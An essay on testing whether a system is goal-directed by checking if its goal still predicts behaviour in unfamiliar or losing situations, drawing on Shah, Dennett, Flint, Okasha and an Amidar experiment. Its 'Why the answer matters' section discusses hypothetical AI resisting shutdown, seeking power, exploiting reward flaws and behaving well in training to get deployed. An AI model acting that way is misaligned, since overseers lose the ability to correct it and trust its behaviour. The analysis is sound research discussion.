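# Testing for agency by whether a system keeps pursuing its goal in unfamiliar and losing situations

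## The test and the ideas it needs

The persistence test is a way to judge whether a system is an agent, meaning that it acts in pursuit of a goal. A tester puts the system in situations that are unfamiliar or in which it is losing, and checks whether the same goal still predicts what it does. Behavior in ordinary conditions often doesn't show whether a system has a goal, because a system with a good stock of fixed responses may behave identically to one with a goal.

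The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, describes two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the minimax algorithm, which takes the board and the rules, works through the ways the game could continue, scores each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, and picks the move with the best result against an opponent who plays perfectly. The other looks up its move in a table that lists one for every position. If the table contains the minimax moves, the two programs play identically.

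Suppose the winning condition changes so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax program scores the endings by the new rule and still plays perfectly. The table program keeps making its old moves. When it has two marks in a row and the third square is free, it completes the row, which used to win but now loses. Shah comments that the minimax program looks like it is "trying to win", while the table program does not.

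Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, derived a table of 22 entries that lets a program play ordinary tic-tac-toe without ever losing, by lookup alone. An unbeaten record at the game is therefore poor evidence that the player has a goal. In a sense, a goal did produce the table, since whoever filled it in wanted good moves, but the persistence test concerns the system rather than its maker. When a reader raised the maker's goal under Shah's essay, the reply was that such a goal need not be internal to the system.

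### States, policies and training

A few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, let us apply the example more widely. A state is the situation in which the system has to act. In tic-tac-toe it consists of the marks on the board, whose turn it is and the rules in force. An action is something the system can do in that state, such as putting an X in a free corner. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that gives the system's action in each state. It can be a simple table of states and actions or involve a long search, so having a policy doesn't imply that the system has a goal. Shah's two programs have the same policy for the ordinary game and different policies for the reversed one.

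Reward is a number that scores what happens during training, for example 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. To see what it does, take a third program that begins with no strategy and learns by playing many games as X. For each state *s* it keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of its chance of winning from there. The estimate is 1 for boards with three Xs in a row, 0 for boards on which it has lost or drawn, and 0.5 for everything else to begin with. The program usually makes the move that leads to the state with the highest estimate. After such a move, it shifts the estimate for the earlier state a little way towards the estimate for the later one:

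*V*(*S*ₜ) ← *V*(*S*ₜ) + α [*V*(*S*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*S*ₜ)]

Here *S*ₜ is the state before the move, *S*ₜ₊₁ is the state after it, and α is a small positive fraction that sets the speed of learning. Over many games, the final results come to influence the estimates for earlier positions, and the program becomes good at beating the opponent it practised against.

The training distribution is the range of situations a system meets in training and how often it meets each one. For the learning program, this depends on the opponent. If the opponent goes first and always opens in the centre, the program gets plenty of practice answering that opening but none answering a corner opening. A corner opening would then be an out-of-distribution state, meaning one that came up never or very rarely in training. The program's estimates for the positions that follow it would still be 0.5, so its reply would be arbitrary.

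The reversed rule also takes the learning program out of distribution, but with a different result. Its estimates still rank three Xs in a row highest, so in positions like those it practised, it would play skilfully towards an outcome that now loses. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new state. This failure is easy to confuse with a loss of skill.

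A losing state is one from which the system cannot reach its goal unless the opponent or the environment makes a mistake. In tic-tac-toe, this happens when the opponent threatens to complete two rows at once and the player can block only one. Good players rarely reach such states. A table of perfect play doesn't need entries for them, and a minimax program that starts from an empty board never reaches one, so a tester has to set up the position by hand to see what the program does there.

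### The test in four steps

The persistence test, stated generally, runs as follows.

1. Name a candidate goal, which is the goal the tester supposes the system to have, before seeing any results.
2. Choose states outside the system's routine, including losing ones where possible.
3. Work out what a system with that goal, and with this system's information and abilities, would do in those states.
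4. Compare that prediction with what the system does, and with what a goal-free account would have predicted.

A goal-free account treats the system as a device that maps inputs to outputs by a fixed rule. In the tic-tac-toe case, the candidate goal is to win under whatever rules are in force, and the chosen states are positions in the reversed game. A player with that goal would avoid completing a row whenever it had a choice, as the minimax program does, whereas a device would repeat its old move, as the table program does.

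The first step, proposing a goal, matters more than it seems to. Someone could propose that the table program's goal is to follow its table, and by that description it succeeds in every state. Shah rules out such goals, along with ones like picking actions that start with the letter A, but concedes that he does not know how to draw the line in theory. Formal measures of goal-directedness, the degree to which a goal explains what a system does, face the same difficulty. The wording of a sensible goal also matters, because "win" and "get three in a row" describe the same behaviour in every ordinary game and differ only in the reversed game.

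For the second step, the tester needs to know something about the system's history. Shah mentions OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against copies of itself. A tester who knows this can guess that the program never faced certain tactics, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. The tester can use the same knowledge to make the goal-free prediction in step four.

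People disagree about how far outside the routine a tester should go. The online essay *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that "trying to win" describes a chess program well only within the domain of valid moves. The program does not react when its opponent makes an illegal move, and it does not seek out more games in order to win more of them. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, replied that chess programs are safe because they can do so few things, not because they lack goals. The two sides largely agree about what chess programs do. A program that can only output legal moves is unable to look for more games, so its failure to do so is not evidence of what it would do with wider abilities. Likewise, passing a test on strange chess positions is not grounds to expect that a program would pursue the same goal away from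 the board. But the essay also observes that chess programs do not bait weaker opponents into making mistakes, which a tester could check using only legal moves.

### The intentional stance

Most versions of the test build on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett considered how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. One could take the physical stance and trace the flow of energy through the machine using the laws of physics, which would work in principle and be hopeless in practice. One could take the design stance, assume that the machine works as its builders meant it to, and follow its program step by step. But the best chess computers had already become too complex even for their own designers to do this. A human opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance: work out the most rational move, given the goals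 and rules of chess and the information the machine has, and expect that. ("Intentional" is a philosopher's term here. It refers to beliefs, desires and other states that are about something, and has little to do with doing things on purpose.)

Predictions of this kind are seldom exact. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett points out that a typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. The intentional stance often cannot predict the exact move, but it shortens the list sharply. A tester at step three should expect a similar shortlist, and should count the prediction as a success when the system's action is on the list and the goal-free account would have predicted an action that is not.

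Dennett counts any system that the intentional strategy predicts well as an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). He saw the risk that this would count everything as an intentional system. For example, one could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett answers that these beliefs and desires add no predictive power, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. This is why the persistence test requires the tester to commit to a goal beforehand and compare it with a rival explanation that assumes no goal.

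Shah's table program is a harder case than the lectern. In ordinary games, the assumption that it is trying to win predicts its moves as well as it predicts the minimax program's, and may be the only practical way for an opponent who has never seen the table to predict them. So the intentional stance does not separate the two programs if one checks it only on ordinary games. The persistence test adds the condition that one must also check it in unfamiliar and losing situations. Dennett comes close to this condition in discussing thermostats. A simple thermostat's mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment, and nothing inside it would change. A system with richer senses and more ways of acting would detect a change in its surroundings and adjust to it.

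Before the test, the tester has to specify both the goal and the information the system is assumed to have. Otherwise, an observer could reconcile almost any action with almost any goal by attributing a suitable false belief to the system. People who take the intentional stance often make this kind of adjustment. When a person does something unexpected, observers first revise their assumptions about what the person knew, or how much the person valued one goal over another, and only later doubt that the person is rational. Dennett describes this as normal practice, and it usually works well with people.

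Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to the whole approach in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett would grant part of this. He says observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds once they adopt it is an objective matter. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's view for AI researchers, recommends that people stop debating whether a system "is" an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one. That seems to be enough for the persistence test, because it is much harder to build a model that predicts behaviour in states that played no part in building it than one that fits behaviour after the fact.

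According to the same summary, the intentional stance fails under some changes in conditions, just as knowing a computer's design doesn't help predict what it will do in liquid helium. A test that leaves a system unable to act reveals nothing about its goal.

### Why the answer matters

If a system has a stable goal, an observer who knows the goal can predict something about its behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. Several arguments about AI risk depend on such predictions. The best known concerns shutdown, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if its designers never gave it any wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets this reasoning against the view that an AI would resist only if someone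 explicitly programmed it to preserve itself. Shah notes that the coffee argument is a prediction about a novel circumstance, in which a human is trying to turn the machine off.

The argument also applies to goals other than coffee. Thornley writes in *The shutdown problem* that we cannot know for sure which goals future agents will have, but many goals would give them an incentive to prevent shutdown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds gaining power and self-improvement to the list of things that would help with almost any goal.

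Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, calls the usual form of this argument imprecise and "anything but watertight". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lays it out as a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that, for a wide range of goals and situations, agents would improve their chances of achieving the goal by preserving themselves. The conclusion is that agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation in those situations. The paper holds that deriving catastrophic difficulties with shutdown from this requires substantial further assumptions. Even as worded, the argument moves from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. That step requires the agent to actually do what serves its goal in a situation unlike those it is used to. The persistence test examines whether a system does this, and a system like the table program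 would not.

Training makes the question more pressing because it can reward the same behaviour in systems with quite different aims. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) observes that rival theories of what will drive advanced AI share a justification, namely that each proposed motive would produce behaviour that scores well in training. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three possibilities. An AI might want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. It might want long-run power and behave well in training so that it gets deployed. Or it might be a "kludge", a bundle of habits that happened to score well. All three would exploit the same flaws in the scoring when they could. Outside training, the post argues, a capable reward-seeker would look for inventive ways to get what it wants, whereas the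 kludge would be unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. Shah's two programs differ in the same way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that, as AI systems become more capable, success at a task becomes weaker evidence that their aims are the intended ones.

Shah cautions that saying an AI pursues a goal can mean two different things. It may mean that predictions based on the goal are accurate and precise even in new situations. Or it may mean only that nobody understands the system well and "it wants something" is the best model anyone has. Forecasts that the system will resist shutdown or gather power are much better supported in the first case. In the second, they extend a rough model to extreme scenarios, where Shah says people should be much less certain.

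## Defining agency by persistence towards a goal

The idea that an agent keeps pursuing its goal when conditions change is much older than AI. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have used versions of it to define purpose or agency. Their definitions differ on what must persist and how much change it must persist through, which affects what a persistence test can establish.

### Definitions from 1890 to 2025

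In 1890 the American psychologist William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never travel round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. He varies his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block them. James concluded that pursuing future ends, and choosing means to reach them, is the mark of a mind.

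James also reported an experiment that altered the animal rather than its surroundings. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the stump sometimes waves uselessly in the air, but the frog will often wipe the knee with its left foot. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes took the switch to the left foot as a sign of purpose, since a simple trigger mechanism would keep moving the right leg. James did not say whether they were right about frogs, but he adopted the principle behind their argument.

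By the 1940s engineers were building machines that corrected their own course. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics* it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. A heat-seeking missile meets this condition because the target's heat guides it throughout its flight, whereas an ordinary shell can't be influenced by its target after firing.

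Philosophers of biology wanted a definition that would cover organisms as well as machines. Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed one between 1950 and the 1970s, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises what their versions share as two properties:

- Plasticity: the system achieves a specific outcome from different starting positions, or by alternative causal paths.
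- Persistence: when disturbances inside or outside the system occur within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A disturbance here is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. A falcon hunting in a field has both properties, because it can reach its prey from wherever it starts and adjusts its flight when the prey moves. These philosophers deliberately wrote their definitions in terms of only causes and outcomes, because they hoped to explain what a goal is without presupposing desires, intentions or other goals. Under these definitions, a machine's goal can also differ from its designer's. Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in 1950 that somebody could design a weapon and find that its actual organisation directs it at innocent people.

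In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint offered a definition in terms of physical configurations. An optimizing system, on this account, tends to evolve towards one of a small set of target configurations, starting from anywhere in a larger set called the basin of attraction. It continues to head for the same targets if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by making (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it moves its estimate *x* down the slope of that function. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is:

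*x* ← *x* − 0.05 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

Starting from 1, the estimates run 1.2, 1.33, 1.39, 1.41 and settle at about 1.4142. If someone changes the estimate in the computer's memory to 1.7 halfway through, the next two values are 1.40 and 1.41, and the program still arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or produce a wrong answer after such interference. A change to 3 falls outside the basin, because the next step overshoots to −1.2 and the program then settles on the negative root. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one.

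The persistence test applies the criterion from Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which is that a system's behavior in new circumstances must be predictable from some goal. A system can meet this criterion even in a losing situation, provided that it does what someone with the goal would do, whereas Flint's definition requires an optimizing system to be heading for its target.

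Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, proposed in 2020 that agency consists of several abilities, each a matter of degree. The closest to persistence is flexibility, which means adapting plans as circumstances change instead of continuing the same patterns of behaviour. Ngo also lists:

- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones
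- consequentialism, or choosing plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future
- coherence, or internal unity in carrying out the chosen plan

On this account, a system can be an agent in some respects and hardly one in others. A satellite navigation app is slightly consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers around congestion, but it scores low on most of the list. Ngo suggests that an inflexible agent might develop in an environment where one initial plan usually suffices. Its inflexibility would be hard to notice until the environment changed.

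Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, apply the idea to language models that carry out tasks. They divide agency into three dimensions: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. An agent shows goal persistence if it keeps pursuing its core goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first approach fails. They want regulators to be able to limit agency separately from intelligence, and propose adjusting each dimension by intervening on a model's internal activations. An agent running critical infrastructure, for instance, might have high persistence for reliability but little freedom to act without supervision. Boddy and Joseph present the three dimensions as a starting point and do not claim they are sufficient for agency.

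### What the argument supports

The case for using persistence as a mark of agency can be put as two premises and a conclusion.

1. To call a system an agent is to say that a goal explains what it does.
2. If a goal explains what a system does, its behaviour will change with circumstances in whatever way serves the goal.
3. So persistence towards a goal under changing circumstances is a mark of agency.

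The first premise is a choice about how to use the word "agent". Someone who thinks agents must be conscious or morally responsible would reject it. The second premise comes from what it means to explain an action by a goal. If Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet, he would have used the gate if it had been open.

But "mark" could mean that persistence defines agency, so that a system is an agent if and only if it persists. It could also mean that persistence is necessary for agency, so that anything that fails to persist is not an agent, but something that persists might not be one either. Or it could mean only that persistence is evidence of agency, because agents persist more often than other things do.

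The premises support inferring persistence from agency, but the definition also needs the premise that only a goal could make behaviour persist. If the second premise had no exceptions, the premises would support the claim that persistence is necessary for agency. The claim that persistence is evidence of agency can rest on much weaker premises, since evidence can be good without being infallible.

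### Marbles, thermostats and trees

A marble in a bowl is the standard counterexample to the idea that persistence is sufficient for agency. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if someone flicks it, so it has both plasticity and persistence, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Flint does count a ball in a valley as an optimizing system.

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, tried to exclude the marble with a requirement called orthogonality. Roughly, whatever compensates for a disturbance must be able to vary independently of it. The marble is supposed to fail this requirement because the laws of physics tie the force on it directly to its position in the bowl. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the requirement somewhat obscure and judges that no version of this approach has managed to rule out the marble, identify a unique goal for each process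 and allow for goals that the system never reaches. The essay *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring" optimization and points out that people are usually interested in optimization that is unusual, surprising or impressive. That may be true, but what interests observers doesn't give a reason to exclude the marble.

Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. If somebody puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops against it, like the filings against the card. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The ball and robot together can overcome many more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, so they form a stronger optimizing system. This seems right, but persistence then no longer defines agency unless someone can say how much is enough.

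A thermostat does better than the marble, because it can keep a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows. It also has what Flint calls retargetability, because a small change, turning the dial, gives it a new target that it pursues just as reliably. No comparably small change would make a marble roll to a different place. But if someone holds a lamp next to the thermostat's sensor, the heating switches off and the room gets cold. So the thermostat regulates the temperature at its sensor, and "keep the room warm" was the wrong candidate goal. We could say that the thermostat has a very narrow goal or that it has none. Its behaviour is the same on either description, and a tester who knows how it works doesn't need to mention goals.

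A growing tree withstands disturbances that would destroy a thermostat. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, replaces lost branches, and may sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down. Flint nevertheless classifies trees as optimizing systems that are not goal-directed agents. One difference is that we can't divide a tree into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, the way we can separate a robot from the vase it is moving. One reviewer of Flint's definition argued that it leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different environments towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. By that standard, success in surroundings that neither the system nor its ancestors have met is stronger evidence of agency than recovery from a familiar injury.

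The jumping spider *Portia* is a harder case because it passes a test very like James's Romeo test. It makes detours around obstacles while hunting, even when it loses sight of its prey, and it appears to scan the terrain before setting off. Okasha cites experiments which found that the spider follows a rule of thumb rather than planning its route. The rule depends on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and in its usual surroundings it happens to produce the most direct route. An observer who had only seen the spider reach prey by detours could predict its behaviour very well by assuming that it had planned a route. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need a course where following the lines leads away from the prey. The number of obstacles a system overcomes is therefore less informative than whether a simple rule would also have overcome them.

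Okasha draws a more sceptical conclusion from the variety of things theorists have called goal-directed. Explaining how a tadpole becomes a frog does nothing to explain how a salmon finds its home stream. Perhaps such processes have little in common except that they all remind people of someone pursuing a goal, in which case we project goal-directedness onto nature. Okasha thinks the best hope of avoiding this conclusion is to find a shared internal feature, such as a state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. Outward persistence would then be at most a sign of agency.

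### People who don't persist, and a wasp

If persistence were necessary for agency, many people would sometimes fail to qualify. A runner who badly wants to finish a marathon may collapse from exhaustion two kilometres from the end. A feverish traveller who wants to catch the train to Leeds may keep walking back to an empty platform, past a sign showing the right one. Both clearly have a goal but fail to do what it requires. Okasha adds that even healthy people can be erratic. They pursue one thing briefly and then another, and when an action fails they may try a different means, change the goal or give up.

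The test can accommodate the exhausted runner fairly easily, because it allows for abilities and someone who cannot stand is unable to run. The confused traveller is harder to accommodate. A false belief about the platform would explain the behaviour, but a tester who had to specify the traveller's beliefs beforehand would probably not have included it, so the traveller fails the test. The tester could look for independent signs of confusion, such as a high temperature or trouble with simple questions, but these would only explain why the test gave the wrong result.

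An agent can change or drop a goal without failing. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require that purposeful behaviour begin in relation to a goal, adapt to disturbances while it is under way, and end in a meaningful manner, through either success or "coherent abandonment". Their main case is a mistake infants make, in which a baby who has repeatedly found a toy at place A watches an adult hide it at place B, and then reaches for A again. They argue that the baby's behaviour is still goal-directed, and explain the error as a lack of coordination between goals and the movement patterns that serve them. In a persistence test, this baby would look like a device repeating its old move.

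The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most famous example of a creature failing such a test. In the usual story, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow to feed her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. However many times the experimenter does this, she never takes the cricket straight in. The repetition suggests that her apparently sensible care for her offspring is a fixed routine. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and writers on AI still call rigid behaviour "sphexish".

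The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote back through the literature in 2013 and found that the evidence for it had always been equivocal. It began with the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who in 1879 described moving one wasp's cricket about forty times with the same result. But in another colony Fabre tested, the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later researchers also got mixed results. The popular version leaves out the wasps that changed their behavior, so it does not show that digger wasps are automata. It is still a good description of what failing the test would look like, and the omitted results are a reason not to conclude too much from one animal and one kind of disturbance.

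Experiments on rats offer a more careful way to do this. As Okasha explains, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if it depends on whether the animal currently wants the result. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and an experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson also requires the animal to notice when a different action starts producing the reward, a requirement Okasha considers too strict. These criteria apply to an action rather than to the whole animal. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still pursue goals in the rest of its life, and so may a person who drives to the office on a Saturday by mistake.

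### The triviality objection

Another objection applies to every version of the test, including the one that treats persistence only as evidence. If the tester is free to choose the goal, everything will count as persisting towards some goal.

The mathematical form of the objection uses utility functions. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers, and an ideally rational agent chooses actions that make the expected number as high as possible. Take any policy π, however pointless, and let *h* be a complete history of what happens, including the system's own actions. Then define:

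*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises *U* in familiar and unfamiliar states alike. Katja Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

Shah used this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) against a line of reasoning associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent, meaning they will look like maximisers of expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's reply as an argument from two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour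 is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Ngo concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly correct, though a later note on the post withdraws confidence in two of its definitions.

One way to answer the objection is to admit only simple goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but focuses on whether maximising utility is the best explanation of the behaviour. The function *U* above contains the whole policy π, so it is no simpler than a list of what the system does and explains nothing more. For the tic-tac-toe table, such a "goal" would have to include every entry, while "win" is short and covers positions that nobody has listed. But requiring simplicity does not exclude enough, because "always twitch"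 is a very short goal, and so is Shah's example of picking actions that start with the letter A.

The other common answer restricts goals to states of the world, so that a system's own actions count only through their effects. This rules out the twitching, the letter A and the goal of following a table. It also rules out some goals that people really have, such as never telling a lie or dancing for its own sake, and it allows a rock to count as having the goal of staying exactly where it is. Flint's definition excludes the rock because it requires the target set to be smaller than the basin of attraction, and a rock moved a metre to the left does not return.

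Neither restriction follows from the mathematics of utility. Ngo concludes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that we can apply the mathematics non-trivially to real behaviour only by limiting preferences to features that people find relevant, and that it is more honest to talk about goal-directedness and admit the human judgement involved. A commenter on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* says that one needs a separate argument that outcomes are what matters to the agent. The commenter thinks such arguments exist for current AI, since developers increasingly train models by rewarding outcomes. Such training is a reason to propose a goal about outcomes when testing a model, but it does not show that the model has one.

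The triviality objection is another reason to name the candidate goal before the test, because afterwards someone can define π to fit whatever the system did.

### Goals that circumstances hide

Nagel and the others defined goal-directedness by the outcomes a system achieves, so they had trouble with goals that it never achieves. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The obvious way to explain why the cat counts as being after a mouse and not a bird is with a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen in other circumstances. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase and catch it. A persistence test works in the same way, except that the tester creates some of those circumstances.

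Tugby argues that this answer runs into problems that philosophers already know from the study of dispositions, which are properties such as being fragile or soluble. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire fitted with a device, an "electro-fink", that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live before contact, even though current would not flow if a conductor touched it. Being live therefore can't be defined as being such that current would flow on contact. The same problem arises for the cat. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer it some salmon, which it prefers. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, although it is waiting for a mouse now.

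David Lewis tried to repair the definition of dispositions by adding the condition that the thing keeps the relevant internal properties for long enough. With the cat, that means asking what it would do if it kept wanting the mouse. This deals with the salmon but doesn't help when the interference comes entirely from outside. Boron rods can stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without changing the uranium's disposition to undergo one. Philosophers say the rods mask the disposition.

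Tugby describes a masked goal of the same kind. A bird of prey has the goal of killing its prey, but in its surroundings the prey casts unusual shadows that disorientate the bird, so it regularly misses its aim and only wounds the animal. The definition goes wrong at each stage:

1. "If prey appeared, the bird would kill it" is false in these surroundings, so the simple counterfactual wrongly implies that killing is not the goal.
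2. Lewis's repair changes nothing. The bird's internal properties stay the same throughout, because the shadows are outside it.
3. "If prey appeared, the bird would wound it" is true however the prey dodges, so the definition credits the bird with a goal of wounding that it does not have.

A tester who suspected a mask could remove the shadows and see whether the bird began to kill. The tester could also offer prey that was already wounded, which a bird that wanted only to wound would have no reason to attack. Either experiment would help, but the tester would first have to think of the shadows or the rival goal. There can be many rival goals. Scheffler's cat, for example, would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared.

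The definition could require only that the system would reach its goal if there were no obstacles, a proviso similar to one Andrew Woodfield considered in 1976. But as Tugby points out, nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome will occur unless something stops it. That is true of any outcome and any system. The persistence test's allowance for information and ability could make the test trivial in the same way. In a single experiment, the tester can avoid this by writing down beforehand which obstacles will excuse a failure, but a general definition has no such list.

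David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have proposed a less strict account of dispositions, on which a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of cases. This suits the persistence test quite well, because the tester would try many different states, and a mask that operated in a few of them would not determine the result. Someone still has to decide what proportion is suitable and which cases to include, and a bird that lived among misleading shadows would fail in most of the cases an observer was likely to sample.

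Tugby prefers to say that a system's goal-directedness makes the counterfactuals true in normal conditions, rather than the other way around. Goal-directedness is then a real property, perhaps a kind of power, and the bird can have the goal of killing even if it never kills anything. On this view persistence is a symptom of having a goal, which is all that the weakest reading of the argument requires. Tugby acknowledges that impossible goals remain a difficulty, because it is unclear how anything could have a power to bring about what cannot happen. A chess player in a lost position can still win if the opponent makes a mistake, so that difficulty does not quite apply.

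## Kinds of change: new states, new rules and new consequences

The examples so far make a situation unusual by changing different things. A wall between Romeo and Juliet changes the route he needs, but he can still walk and climb. Reversing the winning condition in tic-tac-toe makes a row of three lose. Making food unattractive to a rat changes only whether the rat wants the pellets, and the lever still delivers them. A system can cope with one of these changes and fail at another, so the tester needs to know which one a test makes.

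### New states under the old rules

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the states of a game by how a trained program could end up in them. Let π be the program's policy and α a probability close to 0.

- On-policy states are those the program meets with a probability above α when it follows π from its usual starting point.
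- Off-policy states are those that some other policy would meet with a probability above α, but π does not.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no policy would meet with a probability above α.

Suppose a tic-tac-toe program plays X and always opens in the centre. A board with a single X in the centre is on-policy, while one with a single X in a corner is off-policy. A board with three Xs and one O is unreachable because the players take turns, but it is still valid because the rules determine what happens after the next move. Witty and colleagues don't expect a program to cope with a screen of random pixels, which is not a state of the game.

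An off-policy state can still be in distribution, because a program's policy changes as it learns. A program may have tried corner openings many times before it settled on the centre. A lookup table with an entry for every reachable board could therefore do well in all on-policy and off-policy states. Only an unreachable state is certain to be new to the program, so a tester can use one even without a record of the program's training.

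Witty and colleagues describe several ways to produce off-policy states. The tester can let the program play for a while and then force it to take random actions. The tester can also start it from a position a human player reached, or have it take over halfway through another program's game. For a strong player, lost positions are usually off-policy.

To create unreachable states, the tester has to change the game itself, such as by removing or moving a character. If the tester changes one element at a time, they know what caused any failure. A position taken from a human game, by contrast, may differ from the program's usual positions in a dozen ways. Unlike an adversary, Witty and colleagues did not search for changes that would make the program fail.

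### The Amidar experiment

Witty and colleagues tried these methods on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it covers each line segment. Five enemies patrol the grid, and the game ends when one of them touches the player. They built their own version of the game that let them alter the board and the characters. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates from the screen how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate.

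In one trial, the researchers filled in a single line segment before the game began. This left the player at least as close to completing the board as before, but the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. When they filled in one to four segments, or started the player in a random place, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the game without covering any segments.

If the candidate goal is to score by covering segments, the tester would expect the agent to head for the ones that remain. It could have done so, since it moved around the grid well in ordinary games. Standing still doesn't fit a goal of staying alive either, because these games ended early. The agent's behaviour looks much more like that of a device following a rule that gives no useful action for the new screen.

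Witty and colleagues also compared the reward the network predicted from each state with the reward the agent then collected. In ordinary games the errors were small, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. In off-policy and unreachable states the network always predicted too much reward, and the overestimates were largest where the agent scored worst.

A low score could also mean that the altered game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each altered version and compared its reward with what the original agent earned in the ordinary game. The benchmark agents earned 94 percent as much when the board had an extra segment, 90 percent with random starting places, 77 percent with segments filled in and 74 percent with an enemy shifted along its path. So this kind of network could learn to play those versions well, and difficulty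 does not explain why the original agent stood still. With enemies missing, the benchmark agent earned only 14 percent as much. Removing enemies should hardly make the game harder, so something probably went wrong in that agent's training, and the check is of little use for that change.

The experiment covered only one game and one type of network from 2018. The agent's weakness also depended partly on how it was trained. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much as the original in every kind of unreachable state, even though it had never seen those states either.

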